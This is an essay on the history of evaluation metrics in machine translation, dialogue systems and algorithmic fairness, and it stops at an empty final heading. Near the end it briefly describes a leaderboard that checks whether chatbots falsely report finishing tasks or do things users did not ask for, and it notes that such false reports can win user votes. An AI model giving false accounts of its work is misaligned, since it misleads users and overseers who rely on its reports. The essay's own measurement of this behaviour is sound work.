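*Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) examined 769 translation papers from the main computational linguistics conferences between 2010 and 2020. BLEU appeared in 98.8% of them. In 74.3%, it was used with no other metric and no human ratings, and in 2019 and 2020 this share was 82.1%. Over the same decade, researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics and offered evidence that these agreed with human ratings better than BLEU did. Of these metrics, 89% never appeared in a translation paper at those conferences, apart from the papers that introduced them.

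The alternatives weren't necessarily harder to use than BLEU. chrF, one of the few that caught on, compares sequences of characters instead of words, so "translated" gets partial credit where the reference has "translates". In a 2020 contest in Japanese-to-English translation, one system scored 1.1 BLEU points higher than another, a gap most papers would have presented as a clear win. The second system scored very slightly higher on chrF, and human judges also ranked it first.

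BLEU was fast and practically free once somebody had translated the test set. This explains why researchers preferred it to human ratings, but not why they preferred it to chrF, because many rival metrics were also fast and practically free. Marie and colleagues suggest that researchers wanted to compare their results with earlier ones and felt they knew what a difference in BLEU meant. Reviewers also expected BLEU, and one was "rather suspicious" of a paper that reported only a rival metric, METEOR.

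Before 2015, papers rarely copied other systems' scores from earlier publications, but nearly 40% did so in 2019 and 2020. Copying saves authors from rebuilding a competitor's system. It also makes a metric harder to replace, because an author who switches to a new one has no published scores to copy.

Many of the copied scores were not comparable. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) explains that BLEU has several settings and that the score also depends on how a program splits the reference into words. One system's German-to-English translations scored 31.2 or 33.0 depending on the splitting. On English-to-Finnish, adding a second reference raised the same system's score from 22.0 to 25.3. Post tried to work out which settings seven influential papers had used and could not be sure about four of them, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design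 behind today's language models. The test data was also ambiguous, since one popular English-to-German test set existed in two versions, with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences.

Researchers who study parsing, the analysis of a sentence's grammar, had avoided this problem for almost thirty years by using the same scoring program. The National Bureau of Standards had solved it in speech recognition in 1987 by giving every site the same software. Post wrote a similar program for translation, sacreBLEU. It downloads the test set and reference translations, so that users don't process the references differently, and prints a line that records every setting. Adoption was slow at first, and Marie and colleagues found that papers were still copying BLEU scores in 2020 without using sacreBLEU. *TensorBLEU* (2025), which presents a faster way to compute BLEU during training, describes sacreBLEU as the gold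 standard for published results.

Standard software makes scores comparable, but small differences may still mean little. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) calculated that two systems' BLEU scores must differ by 3.0 points before one can be 80% confident that human ratings would also show a significant difference in the same direction. Researchers had commonly treated half a point as meaningful.

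### A contest for metrics

Replacing a metric requires an accepted way to show that another is better. In translation, the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has provided one. WMT began as a workshop. *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages* (Koehn and Monz, 2006) describes a contest there in which 14 teams translated between English and three other languages, and their results were evaluated with both BLEU and human ratings. Since 2008, WMT has also regularly run a metrics task to evaluate the metrics themselves (meta-evaluation). Metrics score the translations that systems produced for the main contest, people rate the same translations, and the organizers rank the metrics by how well their scores agree with the human ratings.

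The result depends on the quality of the human ratings. As translations improved, ratings from crowd workers became too unreliable, so the organizers turned to professional translators and a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. An annotator reads a passage in context, highlights each error, and gives it a category and a severity. A major error adds 5 points to the score, a minor one 1 point, and a minor punctuation error 0.1, so lower scores are better. A passage too garbled to pick out individual errors gets 25 points. A translation with one major error, two minor ones and a misplaced comma would score 7.1.

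To compare a metric with these ratings, one can go through every pair of translation systems and count how often the metric and the annotators prefer the same one. This is pairwise accuracy, and guessing would achieve about 50%. Its weakness is that it treats a near tie like a decisive win. Since 2024 WMT has used soft pairwise accuracy, which gives each pair a credit of

1 − |p_h − p_m|

and averages the credits. Here p_h and p_m are p-values from the human ratings and from the metric. A value near 0 is strong evidence that system A is better than system B, a value near 1 is strong evidence for B, and 0.5 favors neither. Suppose annotators clearly prefer A, with p_h = 0.02. A metric with a p-value of 0.05 earns 0.97, one with 0.45 earns 0.57, and one that firmly prefers B, with 0.95, earns 0.07. Ordinary pairwise accuracy would give the first two metrics the same credit.

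The contest also produces training data. The developers of COMET-22, a metric from the translation company Unbabel, trained it on people's ratings of translations from earlier WMT contests. It uses a neural network to turn the original, the translation and the reference into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then predicts a quality score from them. It can therefore give full credit to a paraphrase that shares few words with the reference. Google's MetricX works similarly. Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) trained the version in *MetricX-24* first on overall ratings and then on a mixture of these and MQM scores, and added artificial examples to make it more robust. MetricX-24 can also score a translation without a reference.

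In 2024 these learned metrics won easily. Averaged over three language pairs, MetricX scored 0.721 and COMET-22 scored 0.688, while BLEU scored 0.589 and finished near the bottom. To check whether the test was too easy, the organizers also included metrics that lack essential information. One of them, Sentinel-cand, is given only the translation, without the original or the reference, so it can't assess whether the meaning is right. It scored 0.650, well ahead of BLEU. This is a poor result for BLEU, but it also means that a metric could do fairly well in the contest just by detecting the kind of text that good systems write.

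The contest is not fully neutral either. Google and Unbabel paid for the 2024 annotations and also develop metrics that the contest ranks. The organizers published all the annotations, so others can check them.

### BLEU overtakes COMET

The 2025 contest covered 16 language pairs, many of them new, with longer and deliberately difficult texts. The organizers also asked twelve general-purpose language models to judge translations, using a standard prompt and no special training. The results, averaged over the 14 language pairs with references, were quite different from the year before:

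| Metric | Method | 2024 overall | 2025 overall | 2025, comparing systems | 2025, comparing single passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Shared word sequences | 0.589 | 0.657 | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| chrF | Shared character sequences | 0.608 | 0.672 | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| COMET-22 | Trained on human ratings | 0.688 | 0.624 | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted language model | – | 0.669 | 0.849 | 0.489 |

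GPT-4.1 was the best at comparing systems but poor at judging single passages, likely in part because some of its errors are random and cancel out over a whole test set.

More surprisingly, BLEU and chrF both overtook COMET-22. Developers had been optimizing for COMET and similar metrics, which can be done by generating many candidate translations and outputting the one the metric scores highest, or by using the metric's score as a reward in training. To test how much this mattered, Lavie and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the systems that had probably not been optimized this way, mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services. COMET-22's agreement with people rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU's hardly changed (0.770 to 0.769). Goodhart's law thus accounts for the gap between the two metrics when comparing systems, but not for why COMET-22 lost the clear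 lead it held in 2024. The organizers mention the harder texts and wider range of languages as possible causes and say that the result needs more analysis.

BLEU's recovery depended on good references. Its agreement with human judgments was about 0.15 lower in language pairs where the human translation ranked in the middle of the field than in pairs where it came first. Most of the metrics also had trouble detecting a new kind of failure, in which language models wrote in the wrong language, dialect or script, such as Serbian in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic. A second human annotator was much better than the automatic metrics at spotting these errors in Serbian and Bhojpuri. Some of the systems that made them had reached the human evaluation only because an automatic filter had found no serious problems.

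### Better translations are harder to rank

Metrics are least reliable at choosing between two good translations, which is what developers now most need them to do. *In the Blind* (2026) tested three metrics on pairs of high-quality translations from the 2025 contest, and their choices matched people's preferences only 56% to 58% of the time. According to *North Small Translate* (2026), from the AI company Cohere, the 2024 test set is nearly solved for widely spoken languages. Errors there are now so rare that differences in xCOMET, a newer relative of COMET-22, depend more on which words the metric tends to score highly than on actual mistakes.

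References are a weaker standard than they used to be. In the 2024 English-to-German annotations, the two human translations scored 1.84 and 2.12 MQM error points per passage, and GPT-4 scored 1.58. Part of that gap is unfair to the humans, because annotators checked translations of spoken material against a faulty automatic transcript. On news, which did not have this problem, Claude 3.5 still had fewer points (1.00) than either human translation (1.38 and 1.84), though on only 90 passages. *REBEAL* (2026), which uses WMT's annotations from 2022 to 2024, concludes that human references are no longer the best translations and that metrics fail to reflect this.

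The annotators' own ratings may also stop being a useful standard for comparing metrics. *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (2025) ranked human annotators alongside metrics on data from several years of the contest, and found signs that the best metrics may already agree with the official ratings as well as another person would. If so, the ratings can no longer be used to rank the best metrics, because the remaining disagreements could be the annotators' mistakes. The Serbian results suggest that parity does not extend to every language and every kind of error.

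### One metric or one procedure?

None of BLEU's successors has the standing that BLEU had in 2020. Translation researchers instead share a procedure for choosing metrics, with a yearly test, public human ratings and a common program for the analysis. In *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) call for a separate community of specialists to build and audit tests of language models, much as specialized firms came to make microscopes. The metrics task is a partial example of such a community, though some of its participants also build translation systems.

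Unlike BLEU, the procedure does not give authors a score they can compare with one from five years earlier. Learned metrics change with every version, so long-term comparisons require an old version such as COMET-22, which may be less accurate than newer metrics. The standard for human evaluation changes too. In 2025 WMT used MQM for only two language pairs. For the other 14 it used a simpler scheme, error span annotation, in which annotators mark errors without categorizing them and then rate the passage from 0 to 100. Some researchers use other scales and convert the results. *Beyond Prompts* (2026), for example, starts from a scheme with five levels of severity, drops the lowest, and maps the rest onto MQM's minor and major errors.

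For its 2026 contest, WMT (2026) introduced another version, contrastive error span annotation, and extended the task to 21 language pairs. It also replaced references that people had translated from scratch with edited machine translations or synthetic ones. These could favor systems similar to the one that produced them, especially when the metric counts matching words. In a new task, metrics identify passages with no errors, which a user could publish without further checks. In one entry, *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini searches each translation for errors in three passes and labels it error-free if none remain. Because the new human ratings might not match earlier ones, another entry, *Pterodactyl* (2026), set its cutoff where small changes made little difference, even though a different value would have scored higher on the old data.

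WMT has never used automatic scores to decide which translation system is best. In 2025 its organizers published an automatic ranking first, but *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that it might favor systems that use metrics to choose their outputs, and said that a ranking based on human evaluation would replace it. The organizers still used automatic scores to decide which systems people would rate. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced that they would drop this step and have people evaluate every system.

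## Why did dialogue research fail to settle on a score?

Researchers who build dialogue systems, programs that hold conversations with people, had less to check an output against than translation researchers did. Two good translations of a sentence resemble each other in content because both have to keep the meaning of the original, but two good replies to the same message may have nothing in common.

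Researchers didn't settle on a score for either task dialogue or open conversation, although task dialogue was the easier problem. In task dialogue the user wants something definite, such as a flight booking, and a researcher can check whether the user got it. In open conversation there is no task, and the user may simply want to chat.

### Success and its costs

Even in task dialogue, counting successes was not enough to compare systems. In the 1990s, two researchers compared two telephone systems for Italian train times. One asked callers to confirm each detail before it went on. The other included what it had understood in its next question, and callers could object if a detail was wrong. The first system completed more requests, but its conversations were about twice as long, and the researchers could not tell whether completing more requests mattered more than keeping conversations short.

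Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, a framework that they published at AT&T Labs in 1997, proposed to let users' satisfaction decide. They described a task as a list of facts that caller and system must exchange, such as the departure city and the time of the train. Success is then

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

where P(A) is the share of facts that came through correctly and P(E) is the share one would expect by chance. The correction matters because a system that has to identify one of two options will be right by luck more often than one that has to identify one of a thousand. In an invented example, the cautious system got 79.5% of the facts right, the quicker one got 59%, and chance would give 7.9%. Their κ values are 0.777 and 0.555.

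The evaluator also records costs, such as the number of utterances and the number spent repairing misunderstandings, and asks users how satisfied they were. The overall score is

performance = α N(κ) − Σᵢ wᵢ N(cᵢ)

where cᵢ are the costs and N converts each quantity into standard deviations above or below its average. A regression finds the weights α and wᵢ that best predict the users' satisfaction. With data for sixteen invented users, it gave

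performance = 0.40 N(κ) − 0.78 N(repairs)

The quicker system scored higher on average (0.44 versus −0.44), although the cautious one succeeded more often, because repairs annoyed these users so much. With so few users, the difference was not quite significant. Once the weights are known, success and measures such as the number of repairs are enough to predict users' satisfaction without another survey.

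A common metric would have needed the same weights to hold for every system, and Walker and colleagues warned against assuming that they would. Researchers later applied the method to three real systems for email, voice dialing and train schedules. The *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that when they fitted the formula to one system and tried it on another, it worked much better for train schedules than for voice dialing. The formula also could not distinguish between groups of users.

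A repair that a first-time caller tolerates may infuriate someone who calls every day. PARADISE also measures each conversation against the average for its study. In the invented data, a conversation of 23 utterances is 0.83 standard deviations shorter than average. In a service where conversations average 15 utterances with a standard deviation of 5, the same conversation would be 1.6 standard deviations longer than average. A score of 0.44 therefore means only that a system did better than the others in its study. *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) reports that researchers were using PARADISE much less by then, mostly as a baseline for newer methods.

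### Two competitions

DARPA, whose tests had given speech recognition its common score, also funded task dialogue. In 2000, nine groups in its Communicator program had real callers try their telephone systems for planning trips, and the evaluators used PARADISE to analyze the callers' ratings. But the program could not produce a reusable test set as the speech program had. Recorded sentences can be played to any new speech recognizer, but a recorded conversation can't test a new dialogue system, because the caller's answers no longer fit as soon as the system asks a different question.

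Amazon's Alexa Prize, which began in 2016, had the same difficulty with open conversation. University teams built programs that chatted with owners of Alexa speakers, who rated each conversation from 1 to 5. The goal was a 20-minute conversation with an average rating of at least 4. The first winner, from the University of Washington, averaged 3.17 in the final. The ratings were enough to rank the teams in a given year, but researchers outside the contest had no access to Amazon's customers, so they could not produce a comparable number. Later papers were not expected to report a score from either competition.

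### Borrowing from translation

Researchers working on open conversation wanted a score they could compute themselves. From about 2011, some treated a reply as a kind of translation of the message before it and scored it with BLEU, which counts the word sequences an output shares with a human reference. For the reference, they used the reply a person had actually given to that message.

In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) tested whether such scores agreed with people's judgments. They took 20 casual conversations from Twitter and 20 from the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, in which people help one another with a computer operating system. For each conversation they collected five possible next replies: one drawn at random from elsewhere in the data, three chosen or written by different programs, and one written by a person. Twenty-five volunteers rated how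 appropriate each reply was, from 1 to 5. After dropping two who agreed too little with the rest, the researchers computed rank correlations between each metric's scores and the human ratings, where 1 means that both put the replies in the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Compared with human ratings | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, sequences of up to two words | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU, sequences of up to four words | 0.34 | 0.12 |
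| METEOR (also credits synonyms) | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE (from text summarization) | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Average of word vectors | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Another group of raters | 0.95 | 0.96 |

None of the metrics' correlations on Ubuntu was significantly different from zero. Even the 0.34 for the usual four-word BLEU is overstated, because all but four replies scored practically zero, so the ranking came mostly from the smoothing that BLEU software adds.

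The study was small, and BLEU's inventors designed it to score a whole test set, not single replies. Liu and colleagues accept that a larger test might have shown a stronger relationship. But they had chosen replies that ranged from random to human-written, which should have made the good ones easy to spot, and the volunteers agreed readily with one another.

The metric based on word vectors is the clearest example of how a score could mislead. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words with similar meanings have similar numbers. The metric compares the average vector for a reply with the average for the reference. On Ubuntu, one program scored 0.65 and another 0.13, a difference far outside the margin of error. A paper could have reported this as a clear improvement, even though the metric had no detectable relationship with what people thought of the replies.

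### Why paraphrase is not the problem

In one example, a speaker suggests seeing a movie. The human reply rejects the idea and proposes something more active, while a program's reply agrees enthusiastically and mentions a new film about Turing. Both replies are sensible, but they share no words, so BLEU gives the program's reply a score of zero.

A metric such as COMET, which can give a paraphrase a high score, would not help here, because the two replies mean opposite things. Good replies to the same message can differ in meaning as well as wording, whereas good translations of the same text differ only in wording.

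Collecting more references helps a little. A version of BLEU that uses several human-rated references correlated weakly to moderately with human judgments on Twitter conversations. But people would have to write or rate references for every message, and no practical number of references covers all the reasonable answers to a question like "what do you want to do tonight?"

Metrics that don't compare texts had other limits. Perplexity, the standard in language modeling, cannot be computed for a program that picks from stored replies without assigning them probabilities. *On the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems with Next Utterance Classification* (2016) examined a multiple-choice test in which a program picks the real next message from a list. The test is easy to score, but it measures whether a program can recognize a good reply, not write one. *A Survey on Dialogue Systems* (2017) still called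 the automatic evaluation of open conversation an open question, though it noted that researchers had widely used BLEU and related metrics.

### Fifteen meanings of "fluency"

Researchers could instead ask people to judge the output, but they asked them about different things. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 165 papers on programs that generate text, published at the field's specialist conferences between 2000 and 2019. The papers contained 478 human evaluations of some quality and used 204 names for the qualities evaluated. Howcroft and colleagues reduced these to 71 distinct qualities by reading the definitions and the questions put to the raters.

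Papers often used the same word for different things. Across papers, "fluency" referred to 15 different qualities or combinations of qualities, including grammar, readability and how human the text seemed. "Readability" had ten meanings. For 279 of the 478 evaluations, the paper did not define the quality being measured, and for 311 it left out the question that raters answered. Two papers can therefore both report a fluency of 4 out of 5 even if they measured different things, and readers often can't tell whether they did.

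Only 21 of the papers were about dialogue, so these figures describe text generation in general. The count of 71 is also rough. When nine of the researchers classified the same papers separately, their agreement on which quality a paper had measured was only 0.12, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They attribute this partly to how little the papers explained. Even after much practice, they needed 25 to 30 minutes per paper.

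*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) built on this work with a standard form for recording how an evaluation was done. Readers can use a completed form to tell when two scores are not comparable, but the form doesn't specify which quality researchers should measure.

### Votes instead of ratings

In 2023 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley launched Chatbot Arena, a website that compares chatbots without a reference answer or a definition of quality. A visitor types any message, receives replies from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie.

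A model's share of wins would be a poor score, since it depends on which opponents the model happened to meet. The site instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives every contestant a rating R such that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The site computes the ratings that best fit all the votes. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the votes against its rival, since 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)) = 0.64. A 200-point lead gives 76%. The site first used Elo ratings, which come from chess. They follow the same curve but change after each vote, so the order of the votes affects the result.

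Only the differences between ratings matter, because adding 500 points to every model's rating would not change the votes the formula predicts. The method assumes that the votes are a fair sample of each model's performance, that if model A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C, and that every model is linked to every other by a chain of contests.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

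By 2025 companies and journalists treated Chatbot Arena as the standard ranking of chatbots. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of two million of the site's contests between 243 models in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had submitted its own models and suspected that the site was showing them to visitors too rarely.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that a few companies had privately tested many unreleased variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, and could then choose which variant's score to publish. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4. No academic laboratory tested any privately during the three months of monitoring.

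Choosing the best of several scores breaks the assumption of a fair sample, because the highest score is partly luck. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which ran the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error, about 20 points each way, overlapped. That is true, but a company that can submit the same model repeatedly and keep the best score benefits from this kind of error.

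The main dispute is over how much testing many variants raises a model's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent figures from its simulation, about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. LMArena replied that the simulation's result depends on the assumed spread of the variants' scores. It put the real gain at around 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and said the gain shrinks as new votes come in.

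The two estimates measure different things. With 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, and the luckiest of 50 equally good variants should score about 14 points too high. LMArena's 11 points is therefore roughly what luck alone would produce. A 50-point gain from 20 variants would require their scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, so most of the gain would have to come from real differences between them. Such differences are plausible because two versions of another Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, though their margins of error overlap.

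If the differences are real, voters do prefer the chosen variant, and LMArena sees no harm in helping companies find it. The programmer Simon Willison, who blogged about the organizers' first short replies, was disappointed that they ignored the incentive this gives companies that can hide their failures to keep trying variants until one suits the voters. The model on the leaderboard may also differ from the one customers get. Meta's Llama 4 entry was an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version Meta released ranked far lower.

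Companies also learn from the messages that visitors send to their models. OpenAI's models received an estimated 20.4% of this data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of such data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from the site's questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model gained little on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the experiment does not measure a gain in human votes. It still suggests that the data might help a model win votes, because ArenaHard's results correlate closely with the site's.

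Another disagreement is mostly about which models count as open. LMArena accused its critics of putting open models at 8.8% of the leaderboard when the true figure was 40.9%. The critics' paper gives 8.9% as the share of fully open-source models, whose training data and code are public as well as their weights. Adding the open-weight models brings the share to 38.6%.

Singh and colleagues found that 205 models had nearly vanished from the contests, though the site listed only 47 as retired. The organizers then promised to mark retired models clearly. If a developer had tested more than ten variants of a model at once, they would also label its score provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. Fresh votes remove the luck from a score, but they don't reveal the variants that failed, which the critics had wanted the site to publish.

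### Preference or quality?

The criticism did little damage to the standing of the site, which shortened its name to Arena in early 2026. In June, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that people had cast more than 10 million votes and that annual revenue had reached a rate of $100 million, from selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion. Because Arena sells evaluations to AI developers, many of the companies it ranks are also potential customers, whereas the groups in DARPA's speech tests were not potential customers of the bureau that scored them.

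Companies that sell chatbots now accept Arena's rating, a single number that one outside party computes for all of them. Arena did less for dialogue research, because a graduate student with a new method can compute BLEU in seconds but can get an Arena rating only by putting a working model online and waiting for thousands of strangers to vote. There is still no single metric that most dialogue papers report.

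In open conversation, quality is hard to define except as what people prefer, so a vote is a reasonable measure. But Arena's visitors also ask for computer code, facts and advice. Replies to these requests can be pleasant but wrong, and people who needed to ask often can't reliably spot the mistakes.

The top Arena scores suggest that votes now miss much of the difference between models. In IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly report on Arena, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the ranking for November 16 to 22 with 1527, and the model in seventh place had 1503. By the formula, the leader would win only about 53% of votes against the seventh-place model. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model, had the same score as the company's older Claude Opus 4.6. Fable 5.2 had only just entered the ranking, so its score may change. But if the tie is real, either the newer model's extra ability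 doesn't improve its answers to what most visitors ask, or visitors can't see the improvement.

Arena has begun to measure some of what votes miss. Its BullshitBench tests whether a model challenges questions that rest on a false premise. Across more than 80 models, the rate of clear challenges ranged from 2% to 91%. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) describes an alignment ranking that Arena added in October, which checks whether a model does things the user didn't ask for, misattributes statements, or falsely reports that it has finished a task. A false report of success may well win a vote, since the user is likely to be pleased until they find out it is false.

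## Why can fairness not be reduced to one number?

Fairness researchers study whether automated decisions treat groups of people justly. Unlike researchers who evaluated open conversation, they often have a right answer to check a system's output against. In their best-known dispute, over software that predicts which criminal defendants will reoffend, both sides used the same records and the same definition of reoffending, but they reached opposite conclusions about whether it was fair because they computed different rates.

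### Two readings of one table

The company Northpointe, now called equivant, developed COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. It gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica published an analysis of scores from Broward County, Florida, after looking up whether police had arrested each person again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives these totals, where "flagged" means a score of 5 or more and "reoffended" means a new arrest:

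| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |

ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they later reoffended. Among those who did not, COMPAS had flagged 45% of the Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% of the white ones. Among those who did, it had failed to flag 28% of the Black defendants and 48% of the white ones. Its mistakes therefore tended to hurt Black defendants and help white ones.

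Northpointe judged COMPAS by the share of flagged defendants who reoffended. That share was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, so a flag indicated nearly the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. In equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, the company "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion that its scores are racially biased.

Some critics also thought a cutoff of 5 was too low, but when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely flagged. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, reported an error in the datasets ProPublica built for its two-year analysis. Too many or too few reoffenders in the data would change the 63% and 59%, but not the 45% and 23%, which come only from people who did not reoffend.

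### Four definitions

A is a person's group and S is the score. The prediction Ŷ is 1 if the program flags the person, and Y is 1 if the person reoffends.

Demographic parity requires the program to flag the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

COMPAS flagged 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants, so it is far from meeting this definition.

Equalized odds requires the groups to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate:

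P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

This was ProPublica's standard. Northpointe's was predictive parity, which requires flagged people to be equally likely to reoffend whichever group they belong to:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b)

The probability in this formula is the positive predictive value, or PPV. Calibration makes the same demand of every score, not just of the flag:

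P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b), for every s

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that COMPAS roughly satisfies both calibration and predictive parity. Calibration means that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in each group, and predictive parity means that people flagged as high risk reoffend at the same rate in each group. A score can be calibrated without satisfying predictive parity, because the flagged people in one group might mostly have scores of 9 and 10 while those in the other mostly have 5s and 6s. Some researchers also use "calibration" for a stricter condition, in which the score must match the reoffending rate, so that 30% of the people in each group with a score of 0.3 reoffend.

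### Why the definitions conflict

Chouldechova proved that ProPublica's and Northpointe's standards are incompatible whenever the groups reoffend at different rates. Take a group of N people, and let p be its base rate, the share who reoffend. If FNR is the false negative rate, the program correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) people. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

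FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose PPV is 0.7 and FNR is 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people:

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 350 | 210 |
| Wrong flags | 150 | 90 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
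| False positive rate | 0.30 | 0.13 |

The program would have to wrongly flag 210 people in the second group to raise that group's false positive rate to 0.30 while catching the same number of reoffenders. Only half its flags in that group would then be correct. It could instead lower the first group's rate, but only with better information about that group's members or by missing more of its reoffenders.

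In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If we put the white base rate into the formula and keep the other figures for Black defendants unchanged, their false positive rate falls from 45% to 27%. The difference in base rates alone could therefore account for most of the gap that ProPublica found.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores meant as probabilities. Unless a method predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate, it cannot meet all three of these conditions: calibration in the stricter sense, equal average scores across groups for people who reoffend, and equal average scores across groups for people who do not.

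A few lines of algebra show why. If scores are calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of its members who reoffend, so the group's average score is p. Let y be the average score of those who reoffend and x the average of those who do not. Then (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

Both groups must have the same x and y. If p differs between the groups, the only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. If p is the same, giving everybody a score of p meets all three conditions, but that score is useless for telling people apart. The proof holds however the scores are produced, so a judge who estimates probabilities by intuition faces the same limits.

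### Which error matters?

A field can agree on one metric even when the quantities it combines conflict mathematically. In object detection, precision and recall usually conflict, and computer vision researchers combined them in average precision without much argument over how to weight them. The weighting is harder to settle in fairness because the errors harm different people. A false positive can lead a court to keep someone in jail who would have committed no crime, while a false negative can lead it to release someone who then hurts a stranger.

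Chouldechova calculated the effect of unequal error rates under a simple policy that gives people flagged as high risk a longer sentence. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average sentences equals the extra time multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a flag adds ten months, ProPublica's figures imply that Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two months more on average than their white counterparts. But courts sometimes use risk scores to decide who gets help, and then a false positive may be a benefit.

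One could combine the errors into a single number by giving each type a weight, but which group has the higher total depends on the weights. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone. With equal weights, COMPAS's errors total 0.36 per Black defendant and 0.33 per white defendant. If a missed reoffender counts 2.6 times as much as a wrong flag, the totals are 0.59 and 0.63. Both calculations also add harm to defendants to harm to the people they might hurt, which many people would refuse to do.

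Moral disagreement would also be less of a problem without the theorems. If one program could satisfy every definition, a court could require all of them, and nobody would need to decide which matters most.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, call fairness an "essentially contested construct", meaning that it has several understandings that depend on context and sometimes conflict. In their view, the COMPAS dispute was about values, and conducting it as a mathematical argument over the right formula made it harder for the people most affected to take part. Individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar treatment, is contested too, because people disagree about what makes two people similar. A fairness metric therefore has construct validity only relative to a stated understanding of fairness.

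Fairness has no common metric partly because a change that makes a program fairer on one understanding of fairness often makes it less fair on another. Translation quality is a vague idea too, but researchers could adopt BLEU because a clearly better translation is usually better on most people's understanding of quality.

Jacobs and Wallach also question the ground truth. COMPAS predicts arrests, not crimes. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same behavior, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing. A program could then predict arrests equally accurately for both groups and still treat Black defendants unfairly. In speech recognition, by contrast, both camps agreed that the right answer was the words the speaker said.

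### Living with the theorems

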